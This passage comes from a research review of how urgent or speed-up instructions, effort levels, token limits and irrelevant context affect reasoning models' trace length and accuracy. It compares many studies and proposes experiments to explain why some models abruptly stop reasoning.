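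The DeepSeek model's original score is also suspiciously low. Guessing would get 25% on four-option questions, and Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary model from which DeepSeek made this one, got 49.0% in the same experiment. Perhaps many of the reasoning model's answers hit a length limit or came out in a format that the grading software couldn't read. If so, the urgent sentence might have raised the score just by reducing those failures. The model also started only nine points above guessing, so its score had little room to fall. QwQ-32B is the better test because it started at 59.5%.

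The ordinary prompt printed in the paper, which is for mathematics, already asks the model to solve the problem "efficiently and clearly". The experiment may therefore have compared a mild request for efficiency with a strong one.

### Why less reasoning can be harmless

A shorter trace isn't necessarily worse, because reasoning models often overthink. They produce long, repetitive reasoning that adds little and sometimes leads them away from a right answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes reasoning as a loop in which a model proposes an approach, develops it, and checks the result. Overthinking can arise at any of these stages. A model may list many approaches without following a promising one to the end, or work through a trivial problem at great length. It may also fail to detect that it already has the right answer,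 and so keep checking or start again.

Several studies found that accuracy rises with reasoning length up to a point and then declines. Wrong answers also tend to follow longer reasoning traces than right ones. But a hard question can cause both a long trace and a wrong answer, so cutting the trace short wouldn't necessarily help.

The finding that models often reason too much on easy problems and too little on hard ones would explain why hurrying doesn't lower accuracy on GSM8K but can lower it considerably on AIME. It also fits the token counts of Wang and colleagues, whose six models shortened their output by an average of 10.6% on OpenbookQA, 8.4% on GSM8K and 5.5% on GPQA. They see this as a deliberate balance between brevity and difficulty, but answers to easy questions may just contain more padding.

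On hard problems, a trace can easily be too short. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that extra text in the input leads models to write shorter traces with fewer checks of their own work. When the researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of such traces on olympiad-style problems, both models they tested became more accurate, whether or not the extra text was still in the input. If an urgent request removes the same kind of checking, it could lower accuracy on hard problems even without causing anything like panic.

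### Urgency in programming prompts

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested urgency together with two other common additions to a prompt, a required output format (none, JSON or XML) and a persona (none, a developer, or a senior developer with 15 years of experience). Urgency also had three levels. At the moderate level, the prompt stressed the importance of the task and asked for thorough, accurate work. At the extreme level, it described a production outage with someone's job at stake. The study tested all 27 combinations on 164 short Python problems with five OpenAI models, taking one answer per problem.

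Averaged over the formats and personas, extreme urgency slightly helped all four of the models that don't reason before answering:

| Model | No urgency | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.6% | 78.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 86.2% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 87.7% | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

GPT-4o-mini solved 73.2% of the problems when the prompt combined JSON, the senior persona and moderate urgency, and 73.8% with a plain prompt, a difference of one problem in 164. The paper's main finding is that the combination scored 12.2 points below what the separate effects predicted. That prediction was high because each addition had helped a little, or done no harm, on its own.

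These four models produce no reasoning trace that an urgent request could cut short. The fifth, o3-mini, does reason before it answers, but its results are hard to interpret. It solved only 59.8% of the problems with the plain prompt, and adding any one of the three factors raised this by 20 to 30 points. Jadhav and colleagues attribute the gain to the model's hidden reasoning, and they left o3-mini out of their analysis of separate effects. A fault in the plain condition seems more likely, perhaps in how their software extracted code from free-form replies, because even a persona wouldn't normally help this much.

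The wording of the prompts also limits what the study can show about haste. The moderate prompt is a request for thoroughness, which is nearly the opposite of speed, and the extreme one adds high stakes to the time pressure.

### Newer models

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) compared deadline wordings on two current reasoning models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at low effort. The models had to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. Accepting a good sample earned about one point, accepting a bad one lost about one, and rejecting earned roughly nothing. If an answer came too late, the system rejected the sample. On 240 decisions, the study compared a prompt that allowed 60 seconds with one that stated the real deadline of 2.1 or 10 seconds. The wording changed the average score by at most 0.02 points per decision, though the confidence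 intervals include changes of up to 0.048.

In the larger study that included this test, Opus scored 0.047 under the 2.1-second deadline because most of its answers were late. It would have scored 0.454 if lateness hadn't counted, so its score should have risen sharply if stating the deadline had made it give equally good answers in time. Under the 10-second deadline it scored 0.439, and that score should have fallen if the wording had often made it give up and guess. Neither happened, so the deadline wording apparently didn't speed Opus up usefully or often make it guess. But the task needed little reasoning, so there was little for the wording to cut short. In a related test, Haiku's late answers used a median of only 225 thinking tokens.

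Indirect evidence suggests that the timing of a request matters. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) asked seven current models to choose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. A sentence telling the models that they were under pressure raised a standard measure of impatience 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold after they had already answered the questions once. This is only an analogy, since the choices had no time limit and no right answers. Asking the same questions again may also suggest that the user wants different answers.

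Urgency can also build up over many turns, as in Wang and colleagues' bomb-search game, which has a countdown. Models in the simulated negotiations of *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) closed more deals when reminded at every turn to act with urgency than when given a numeric countdown.

### What differs between the two requests

The two main experiments differ in several ways at once:

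| | Wang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the request arrives | With the question | After 10% to 90% of the trace |
| Whose voice it is in | The user's | The model's own, in the main experiments |
| Warning in the system prompt | None | Speed up if the user interrupts |
| Hard tasks | GPQA-Diamond | AIME and LiveCodeBench |
| Accuracy on hard tasks | Same or higher | Down by up to 30% |

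They also both used GSM8K, where hurrying the model did no real harm whether the request came with the question or early in the reasoning. Both tested the 70B DeepSeek model too. It reasoned at almost full length on GPQA when the urgency came with the question, but wrote much shorter traces and lost substantial accuracy on AIME when the request came early in its reasoning. The timing, the wording or the type of problem must explain the difference.

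The harm could depend a good deal on the type of problem. A model that stops early on GPQA can still guess among four options and be right a quarter of the time. An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess is almost never right. Losing the same amount of reasoning would therefore tend to lower accuracy more on AIME, whether the request came at the start or later.

The effect of voice is harder to separate from the effect of timing. The urgent sentences that Wang and colleagues used come from a user, and the model can decide how to respond, whereas the usual speed-up text reads as the model's own promise. Wu and colleagues also wrote a version in the user's voice, but it closes the reasoning trace before the user's message begins, so the two versions differ both in voice and in whether the trace is still open. Their main text does compare voices for corrections to the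 problem, where a user's message worked slightly less well than text in the model's voice that vouched for the correction. A request for speed may not behave the same way.

None of these experiments gives one model the same request on the same problems both before and during its reasoning. The simplest way to isolate timing would be to repeat the AIME test on GPT-OSS-20B with a cut point of 0%, so that the inserted sentences become the first lines of the trace. The voice, wording, warning and problems would stay the same. If the model panicked as often as it does at 30%, timing would not be the cause. If it didn't, the next step would be to move the request into the user's question, which would show how much the voice matters before the model begins to reason.

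## Is hurried reasoning worse, or only shorter?

A model that hurries could lose accuracy because it reasons carelessly, or because it reasons as well as usual but stops too soon. Final scores don't distinguish these causes, because hurried runs are usually shorter. Carlon and colleagues therefore compared hurried and ordinary runs after the same number of reasoning tokens, and found little sign that hurried reasoning was worse. The hurried runs mostly finished sooner, which helped under a tight limit but lowered accuracy when there was plenty of time.

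Before any reasoning began, Qwen3-14B received a written instruction to hurry, and GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B were set to a lower effort level. The questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro.

### Comparing runs at the same token count

For each question, the researchers had Qwen3-14B reason once with an ordinary prompt and once with an added instruction, such as a request to be concise. They picked a stopping point, say 512 tokens, and recorded which of the two runs had finished by then. If a run had finished, they kept its answer. Otherwise, they made the model answer from its partial reasoning. They repeated this procedure several times per question.

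To read an answer from an unfinished run, they took the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its next token. This gives the model no chance to reason further before answering. They checked the method on finished traces, where it matched the model's own answer at least 98.3% of the time.

Scores obtained this way can still understate how much useful reasoning a partial trace contains. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) stopped seven reasoning models at 1,500 tokens on five multiple-choice benchmarks. The models averaged 71.7% when they had to answer from their own cut traces, about five points below their score with full traces. Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options without writing any reasoning, scored 75.8% after reading the last part of the same traces. Some of that lead comes from Jev's own ability, since it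 scored 68.0% on the questions alone. The possible understatement matters less when both runs go through the same procedure, as they did in the Qwen comparison.

### Why unfinished runs can mislead

At any stopping point, each pair of runs falls into one of four groups: neither run has finished, only the hurried run has, only the ordinary run has, or both have. If hurrying helps only when the hurried run alone has finished, its benefit comes from finishing sooner. If it also helps when neither run has finished, the partial reasoning itself has become more useful.

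Looking only at unfinished runs is simpler but can mislead, because runs on easy questions tend to finish first, leaving those on harder ones. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) gives a small example. Of four runs under way, three currently have the right answer. Two of those three then finish, leaving one run with the right answer and one without. Accuracy among unfinished runs has dropped from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed.

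The same effect appears in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the harder problems in MATH-500. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished runs fell by 4.4 points. The runs that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but the runs that finished were mostly right, and losing them from the group lowered its average by 24.4 points.

Carlon and colleagues' data also show accuracy rising overall while barely changing among unfinished runs. When Qwen3-14B was tested on MMLU-Pro, 52.4% of the answers read from runs still unfinished at 512 tokens were right. By 8,192 tokens, far fewer runs were unfinished, only 5.8% of the total, and 51.7% of the answers read from them were right. Between those two points, accuracy over all runs rose by 16.6 points.

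Comparing pairs in which both runs are unfinished avoids part of this problem, because both runs are on the same question. The result still applies only to questions hard enough that neither run has finished.

### A token limit and a request to be concise

One instruction gave Qwen3-14B a token limit for its reasoning and told it to choose a strategy to suit. This shortened its traces by 12–17%, but the size of the limit made little difference. On GPQA, the median trace was about 3,740 tokens with a limit of 512 and 3,925 with a limit of 16,384, compared with about 4,490 without the instruction. Only 1.9% of runs stayed within the 512-token limit. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) likewise found that models don't reliably keep to a token limit in their prompt.

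At matched stopping points, the token limit changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.3 points on GPQA and by −0.9 to +2.0 points on MMLU-Pro. Only the largest change, +2.0 points at 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, was clearly more than chance.

A plainer instruction did more: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." On MMLU-Pro, it cut the median trace from 1,083 tokens to 679. When the researchers stopped both runs at 512 tokens, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. The four groups contributed to this gain of 3.8 points as follows:

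| State of the two runs at 512 tokens | Share of pairs | Change in accuracy within the group | Contribution to the overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both still running | 61.9% | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| Only the concise run finished | 17.8% | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Only the ordinary run finished | 1.7% | −7.5 | −0.1 |
| Both finished | 18.7% | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Each contribution is the group's share multiplied by its change in accuracy. Most of the gain came from pairs in which neither run had finished, so finishing sooner can't fully explain it. Part of the +4.0 arose because the instruction was still in the prompt when the model answered. Replaying both partial traces under the ordinary prompt reduced the difference to +2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 5.0. The first 512 tokens of a concise trace therefore seem slightly more useful than the first 512 of an ordinary one, perhaps because the model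 gets to the substance sooner.

At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and could easily be chance. In a separate set of runs, the researchers followed the same instruction to later stopping points, where it became a loss:

| Stopping point (tokens) | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, concise | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 58.7% | 63.5% | +4.9 |
| 2,048 | 70.8% | 71.8% | +1.0 |
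| 8,192 | 76.1% | 74.1% | −2.1 |
| 16,384 | 76.5% | 73.9% | −2.7 |

The differences come from unrounded figures. Almost every run finishes within 16,384 tokens, so the last row approximates the accuracy lost by hurrying the model when the user could have waited. The 95% interval for that loss is 1.3 to 4.1 points. On GPQA, the loss was 1.5 points and could be due to chance. Carlon and colleagues treat this set of runs as weaker evidence because they had not stored the exact tokens and random seeds.

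Asking a model for concise reasoning therefore helps when it must answer within 512 tokens, but probably hurts when it has no token limit.

### What low effort gains and loses

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how developers set the effort level, with a short line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. No level has a target length. Carlon and colleagues let a low-effort run finish, then cut the high-effort run on the same question at the same length. The high-effort runs had barely improved on having no reasoning at all, which the researchers had measured separately:

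| Model | Questions | No reasoning | High effort, cut where low effort finished | Low effort, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA Diamond | 40.9% | 41.4% | 55.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU-Pro | 43.4% | 43.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond | 38.9% | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Pro | 48.4% | 49.2% | 75.5% |

Medium effort also led high effort at the point where medium finished. Across both settings, the leads were 14.5 to 26.3 points. In a smaller test with open-ended mathematics problems, where the models couldn't guess a letter, the leads were 33.5 to 42.0 points.

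This comparison favours the lower setting because it is made at the point where the lower-effort run has reached an answer, when the high-effort run may still be setting out the problem. When the runs were compared at a fixed 512 tokens instead, the lower setting's leads shrank to between 2.8 and 19.0 points, mostly from pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished. Such pairs contributed 15.8 of the 19.0 points for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort on GPQA. When neither run had finished, neither setting was clearly ahead, though some of these groups were too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

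Low-effort reasoning looks different from the start. A simple classifier could identify the effort setting from the first 64 tokens of a trace with 70% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The lower-effort traces had more digits and operators and fewer mentions of alternative approaches. So the setting changes what the model writes as well as when it stops, but it did not make the partial reasoning reliably better or worse.

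One result might point to worse reasoning. On MMLU-Pro questions where both the low-effort and high-effort runs finished within 512 tokens, GPT-OSS-20B was 6.8 points less accurate at low effort. These were presumably easy questions that the model had ample time to solve. But the low-effort runs may still have been shorter, which could explain the lower accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B also showed no such loss.

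The model was also highly confident in its wrong answers at low effort. When a finished low- or medium-effort run was wrong, the model gave the right letter a probability below 1 in 10,000 in at least 80% of cases, compared with at most 25% for wrong answers from the cut high-effort traces. A finished trace normally contains a conclusion, and the answer closely follows that conclusion, right or wrong. Users therefore can't rely on the model's confidence to catch hasty mistakes.

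If high effort has time to finish, it usually wins. OpenAI's own scores for GPT-OSS-20B, without tools, show how much the cost of haste depends on the task:

| Benchmark | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 42.1% | 80.0% | 92.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.1% | 72.1% | 91.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56.8% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 80.4% | 84.0% | 85.3% |

Low effort reduces accuracy by 50 points on AIME 2024 but by fewer than five on MMLU. At high effort, the model used more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per AIME problem on average, so stopping early could omit a lot of reasoning.

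The accuracy lost by hurrying also varies widely among newer models. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems ten times per setting. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.3% at low effort to 97.3% at the highest setting tested, and Kimi K3 rose from 65.7% to 90.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 96.7% at low effort, so it had little room to improve and rose only to 99.7%. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained nothing.

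### Recovering from a wrong start

More time helps only if the model can still change its line of reasoning. Carlon and colleagues took Qwen3-14B runs that had ended in a wrong answer, kept the first 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens, and had the model either answer immediately or continue with room for tens of thousands more tokens. Immediate answers were right in 20.0–30.1% of cases, and continuing raised this only to 26.5–38.2%. Between 36% and 56% of the continuations ended on the same wrong answer as the original run. Telling the model how many tokens remained did not consistently help.

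Early mistakes seem particularly hard to undo. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first reasoning step leads to a wrong answer, its final answer is also likely to be wrong. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) restarted failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026 from ten evenly spaced points. In the paper's examples, the model often succeeded from early points, but its success rate fell sharply at some later point and stayed low.

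These low recovery rates probably don't apply to panic. They come from questions the model had already failed, whereas the new errors in Wu and colleagues' study are on problems the model solved when it continued undisturbed from the same point.

Zhou and colleagues tested something closer to an interruption. They took 90 points at which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B already had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem, and inserted a sentence into the trace that announced an error and gave a wrong answer. When the model had to answer immediately, it was right only 32.2% of the time. When it could continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. The insertion greatly reduced accuracy only when the model also had to stop reasoning. An instruction to hurry contains no false answer, so it should do less immediate harm, and a model that keeps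 reasoning after it also has a chance to recover.

Stopping early could in principle improve accuracy by keeping a model from abandoning a right answer. Zhou and colleagues found that this benefit was small. When the same model continued reasoning from 379 points where it had the right answer, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points, and a few problems accounted for most of the losses. Even a stopping rule with access to the correct answers would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points in their test. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* also found that most methods for cutting traces short on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B failed mainly because they stopped before the model had a reliable answer.

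### A token limit that fades

Qwen3-14B's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its next token, may partly explain why the model doesn't respond to the size of its token limit. Carlon and colleagues recorded these states and trained a simple classifier to identify which of four limits had been in the prompt. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the classifier was right 94% of the time on GPQA and 91% on MMLU-Pro. After 64 tokens of reasoning, it was right only 26% of the time on both, and it stayed at or near chance after that.

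A second classifier only had to detect whether the prompt contained a limit. It was right every time at the end of the prompt and 59–70% of the time later, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. So later on there was still weak evidence that a limit had been requested, but almost no information about the number.

The model still had access to the limit, which was in its prompt, and a more sensitive classifier might have found signs of the number that this one missed. But the result fits the model's behaviour, since limits of 512 and 16,384 tokens produced reasoning traces of nearly the same length.

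If an instruction to hurry leaves a similar signal, the signal would be strongest in the first few dozen tokens after the instruction, which is also when models that stop early end their reasoning. Nobody has measured this yet.

### Low effort is not the same as panic

Carlon and colleagues never gave a model a request partway through its reasoning, so their experiments can't show whether such a request causes panic. Their main tests were also multiple choice, so models could have guessed some answers correctly.

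The GPT-OSS results suggest why panic could reduce accuracy so much. A low-effort run is short because the model takes a direct approach from the start. In a high-effort run that ends in panic, the model abandons a much longer approach partway through, roughly as in the high-effort traces that the researchers cut. Both runs may use the same number of tokens, but GPT-OSS-20B scored 55.9% on GPQA at low effort and 41.4% when its high-effort reasoning was cut short. A user who knows in advance that time is short would do better to choose low effort than to start at high effort and ask the model to hurry later.

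Training can widen this gap between reasoning that is planned to be short and reasoning that is cut off. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that cutting a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model off at 2,048 tokens lowered its average accuracy by 30.5 points. Versions trained to reason briefly used about as many tokens as the cut-off model and stayed within 1.4 points of the original. The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of training, because 93.3% of the runs with the 2,048-token limit reached it, and many may never have given an answer.

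Carlon and colleagues' findings are also consistent with the estimate that abrupt stopping explains most of the accuracy lost to panic. Their method could test that directly. For each AIME run in which GPT-OSS-20B panics, researchers could cut the uninterrupted trace at the same token count and make the model give a short answer from both traces, with no further reasoning. If the answers were equally accurate, the speed-up instruction would have lowered accuracy only by ending the trace. If the panicked runs did worse, the instruction must also have harmed the reasoning or the answer itself.

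## Why would a model stop at once instead of speeding up?

No study has established the cause. A good explanation has to account for why models that received the same two sentences reacted very differently. On AIME, GPT-OSS-20B often stopped at once, Qwen3-8B seldom did, and Magistral barely reacted. Several of the explanations below could be true together, even of a single model.

The same experiment can test most of them. Researchers would cut a GPT-OSS-20B trace, insert some text, and count how often the model closes the trace within the next few hundred tokens. The weights are public, so researchers could also measure the probability of the closing marker at each of those tokens, which would need far fewer runs.

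### The wording of the inserted text

Language models continue text with what would normally come next. The usual speed-up text ends with a promise to deliver the solution without delay, and the solution normally follows such a promise. A reasoning model moves from its reasoning to its solution by writing the closing marker, so it may stop because the inserted text reads like the end of a trace. If so, a differently worded request for speed might not have this effect. The single sentence that GPT-OSS added before closing its trace on the lottery problem fits this explanation.

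Qwen3's "thinking budget" gives a more specific reason for suspicion. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes it as a limit that the user sets on the length of the reasoning. When the reasoning reaches that limit, software halts it and inserts the sentence "Considering the limited time by the user, I have to give the solution based ...", followed by the closing marker. Sample code in Qwen's documentation inserts the same sentence and marker.

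Wu and colleagues used this sentence to force Qwen models to stop. Their speed-up text is meant to let the model continue, but it repeats the sentence's first seven words exactly, including the odd grammar. If Qwen3 had learned that these words come just before a closing marker, the speed-up instruction would have worked much like a forced stop.

Qwen3-8B probably had not learned to stop in response to Qwen's own phrase. According to Qwen's report, the ability to answer from unfinished reasoning "is not explicitly trained" and emerges from teaching the model to respond both with and without thinking. Qwen3-8B should also be the model most sensitive to the phrase, yet GPT-OSS-20B, from a different developer, panicked eight times as often on AIME. The shared phrase is therefore unlikely to explain much, but the promise to deliver the solution could still affect both models.

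In another experiment, Wu and colleagues combined a correction with a request for speed, and the combined text did no extra harm to accuracy. It included both the phrase about limited time and the words "deliver the solution without delay". Perhaps neither phrase does much harm when the last words call for more reasoning, as they did here. This is only a hint, because a corrected problem also gives the model new work to do, and the researchers compared accuracy, not the number of abrupt stops.

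A direct test would vary the request for speed and the ending separately. One version would ask for speed and end with the promise, and another would ask for speed but end with an unfinished line such as "The quickest remaining step is". A third would keep the promise but not mention time. If the model stops abruptly whenever the promise is there, and rarely when it isn't, the promise is the cause.

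*Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret "some" and "or", includes a control meant to separate the effect of mentioning limited time from the effect of the cut itself. The researchers capped Qwen3's thinking at between 64 and 2,048 tokens and ended it with either Qwen's stop sentence, which mentions limited time, or a bare closing marker. Both end the thinking, so the comparison can show whether the sentence changes the answer but not whether it makes a model stop.

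### No practice at changing pace

Models may also have learned to reason at full length or not at all, with little practice at anything in between. According to Qwen's report, its flagship models first learned from long reasoning traces, from which Qwen had removed answers that were clearly guesswork. They then practised on 3,995 problems with checkable answers, and the report mentions no time pressure. Next, Qwen added examples with thinking switched off, in which the marker that ends the thinking comes directly after the one that starts it. Smaller models such as Qwen3-8B learned from the larger models' outputs, also with thinking either on or off.

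None of these stages, as Qwen describes them, includes examples of a model receiving a request halfway through its reasoning and taking a shorter route to the end. A later stage rewarded flagship models for following instructions about length, but the report doesn't specifically mention reasoning length. Qwen also writes that a model with both modes "naturally develops" the ability to handle intermediate cases. By this it means answering from an incomplete trace, which is useful after a forced stop but is a different skill from finishing a trace more quickly.

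GPT-OSS is a problem for this explanation because it panicked more than Qwen3, even though it has three effort levels and so was presumably trained to reason at several lengths. Qwen3 can also produce traces of intermediate length. Qwen3-14B wrote much shorter traces when Carlon and colleagues asked for concise reasoning at the start, and *Mid-Think* (2026) describes a way to get medium-length reasoning from Qwen3 using trigger tokens, without further training. These models may lack training in changing pace partway through a trace, since an effort level or an opening request applies to the whole trace.

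Models also differ in how readily they stop reasoning when they aren't told to hurry. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 never wrote a closing marker on some prompts and kept reasoning indefinitely, so the researchers had to impose a limit of 32,000 tokens. They suspect these small models had too little reinforcement learning on their own outputs (training that rewards a model for good results), since larger models in the same families stop much more reliably.

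A model that rarely stops on its own may also be hard to hurry into stopping. This might help explain why Qwen3-8B panicked so seldom, and why the larger GPT-OSS and DeepSeek models responded more strongly to the speed-up instruction than the smaller ones. But nobody seems to have checked whether the two tendencies are correlated.

To test whether missing practice is the cause, researchers could train one copy of a model on traces in which a speed-up instruction leads to a few more useful steps and then an answer, and a second copy on the same problems without the instruction. They would then give both copies a speed-up instruction in unfamiliar words. If the first copy stopped at once less often, that would suggest practice matters. If the wording is the cause, rephrasing the instruction should fix the problem without any training.

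### No way to tell how much time is left

A speed-up instruction asks for an answer as soon as possible but sets no deadline. Without a clock, the model cannot compare the remaining work with the time available, and only stopping immediately is certain to be fast enough. Models do seem to track limits poorly. In Qwen3-14B, information about the size of a token limit had almost vanished after 64 tokens of reasoning, and other models have trouble with real deadlines.

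But a model that tracks time badly should run over as well as stop early, and Qwen3-14B mostly ran over. Poor tracking could explain why a model that continues runs too long or too short, but it explains less well why a model would stop within a few words.

The simplest test would be to include the number of tokens left in the speed-up instruction. The number would be 200 in some runs and 20,000 in others, with an updated count every few hundred tokens. If the model stopped abruptly just as often with 20,000 tokens left, a lack of information about time would probably not be the cause.

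### Extra text and fewer checks

Perhaps the request for speed matters less than the fact that there is extra text at all. *Reasoning Shift* offers good evidence that models reason less when unrelated text surrounds a problem. The researchers gave five models the same problems in four ways: alone, after a long passage from Shakespeare's plays, after an exchange about a different problem, or alongside a second problem in the same message. On 400 olympiad-style mathematics problems, adding Shakespeare had these effects:

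| Model | Reasoning tokens, alone | With Shakespeare | Accuracy, alone | With Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | 74.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 23,090 | 19,879 | 82.8% | 80.3% |

Models lost more accuracy when they cut a larger share of their reasoning. The link was looser on GPQA-Diamond, where Gemini's reasoning shrank by 74% after an unrelated exchange, the largest cut in the study, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. With Shakespeare, gpt-oss-120b reasoned 66% less and lost 20.7 points. Kimi was an exception, writing slightly more on the olympiad problems when they followed another exchange.

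Much of the missing reasoning was checking. When a passage of Shakespeare preceded MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning was 12.4% shorter than usual before its first candidate answer and 36.1% shorter after it. Once the model had stated a final answer, it ended its trace 68% of the time, compared with 57% without the passage. The traces showed no sign that the passage had confused the model, which at most briefly dismissed it as irrelevant.

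These traces might have needed fewer checks for some other reason, so the researchers ran an experiment that held the reasoning fixed. They took nearly complete traces, deleted the last 64 tokens, and had Qwen3-32B write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in the prompt:

| Shakespeare in the prompt | Trace ended | New text included "wait" | New text included "but" |
|---|---|---|---|
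| None | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| 128 tokens | 26% | 10% | 38% |
| 16,000 tokens | 46% | 5% | 20% |

Since the model was continuing the same reasoning each time, the differences must come from the prompt. The extra text also raised the model's stated confidence. The researchers asked it to rate partial solutions it had written without the extra text. It gave the top score to 62.0% of them when the prompt contained only the problem, and to 90.4% when the prompt also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare.

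Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the traces that models wrote with a Shakespeare passage in the prompt recovered some of the lost accuracy. Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the passage still in the prompt and to 71.8% with it removed, close to its usual 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B improved less, from 67.8% to 68.5% with the passage and 69.3% without it, compared with its usual 74.5%. Some of these gains are tiny (0.7 points is about three problems out of 400), but the larger gains without the passage suggest that the extra text makes checks less effective as well as less common.

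A prompt asking for maximum effort made gpt-oss-120b reason for longer with and without the Shakespeare passage, but the passage still cut its reasoning by 51%. Further training restored length more successfully than accuracy, so a model can write a trace of normal length and still reason less well. After the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text, the passage barely shortened its reasoning on MATH-500 but still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before that training, the passage had lowered accuracy from 94.5% to 91.4%.

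This may help explain why GPT-OSS abandoned its second count in the lottery problem, but it's a poor explanation for panic as a whole. The speed-up text is only two sentences long, and even 128 tokens of Shakespeare raised the rate of stopping by just five points. Those traces were also almost complete, whereas GPT-OSS-20B panicked most often with about 70% of its original trace left. Inserted text does not always cut reasoning short, either. Models tended to reason for longer when Wu and colleagues inserted corrections instead of requests for speed.

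The neutral text proposed earlier would test this explanation, and varying its length would show whether the amount of text also matters. If neutral text rarely made the model stop, the cause would have to be the speed-up instruction itself or its wording.

### Can a model tell when its reasoning is complete?

A model could respond well to a speed-up instruction if it could detect whether its trace already contained enough to answer. Models seem to have some of the information needed for this. Hu and colleagues' survey reports that models' hidden states contain signals of whether an answer is correct, but that models use these signals poorly when deciding whether to stop. Some models even do the opposite of stopping early and keep reasoning after an instruction to answer directly.

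Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, found further evidence in the probabilities that models assign to their own text. Their method explores several possible traces at once. It extends each one with its most probable next tokens, then keeps the traces with the highest average log-probability per token:

Φ = (1/k) × [log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₖ)]

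Here k is the number of tokens so far, and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token i, given the question and all earlier tokens. A high Φ means that, on average, the model gave high probability to the tokens in the trace. As the search kept more traces, the chosen ones became shorter and more accurate. When the closing marker was a candidate for the next token in these traces, it tended to rank first.

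For comparison, the researchers tried a version that chose traces only by the probability of the latest token. They ran both on 100 MATH-500 problems with a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and varied how highly the closing marker had to rank before the search would accept it:

| Method | Marker must rank in the | Accuracy | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random sampling | – | 84% | 3,126 |
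| Latest token only | Top 8 | 79% | 1,712 |
| Latest token only | Top 6 | 82% | 2,022 |
| Latest token only | Top 4 | 89% | 2,176 |
| Whole trace (Φ) | Top 8 | 92% | 2,213 |

The loosest rule, which accepted the closing marker even when it was only the eighth most probable token, produced the shortest traces and the lowest accuracy. With a stricter rule, the model used fewer than 500 additional tokens and solved ten more problems. A speed-up instruction could plausibly reduce accuracy in a similar way. If it makes the closing marker more probable throughout the trace, the model will often stop at points where the marker would otherwise have been unlikely.

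Huang and colleagues conclude that models "implicitly know" when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this ability. That may slightly overstate the case, because their method compares many possible traces, while a model in ordinary use writes only one. The results also don't show whether a model 30% of the way through an AIME problem can recognise that its work is unfinished.

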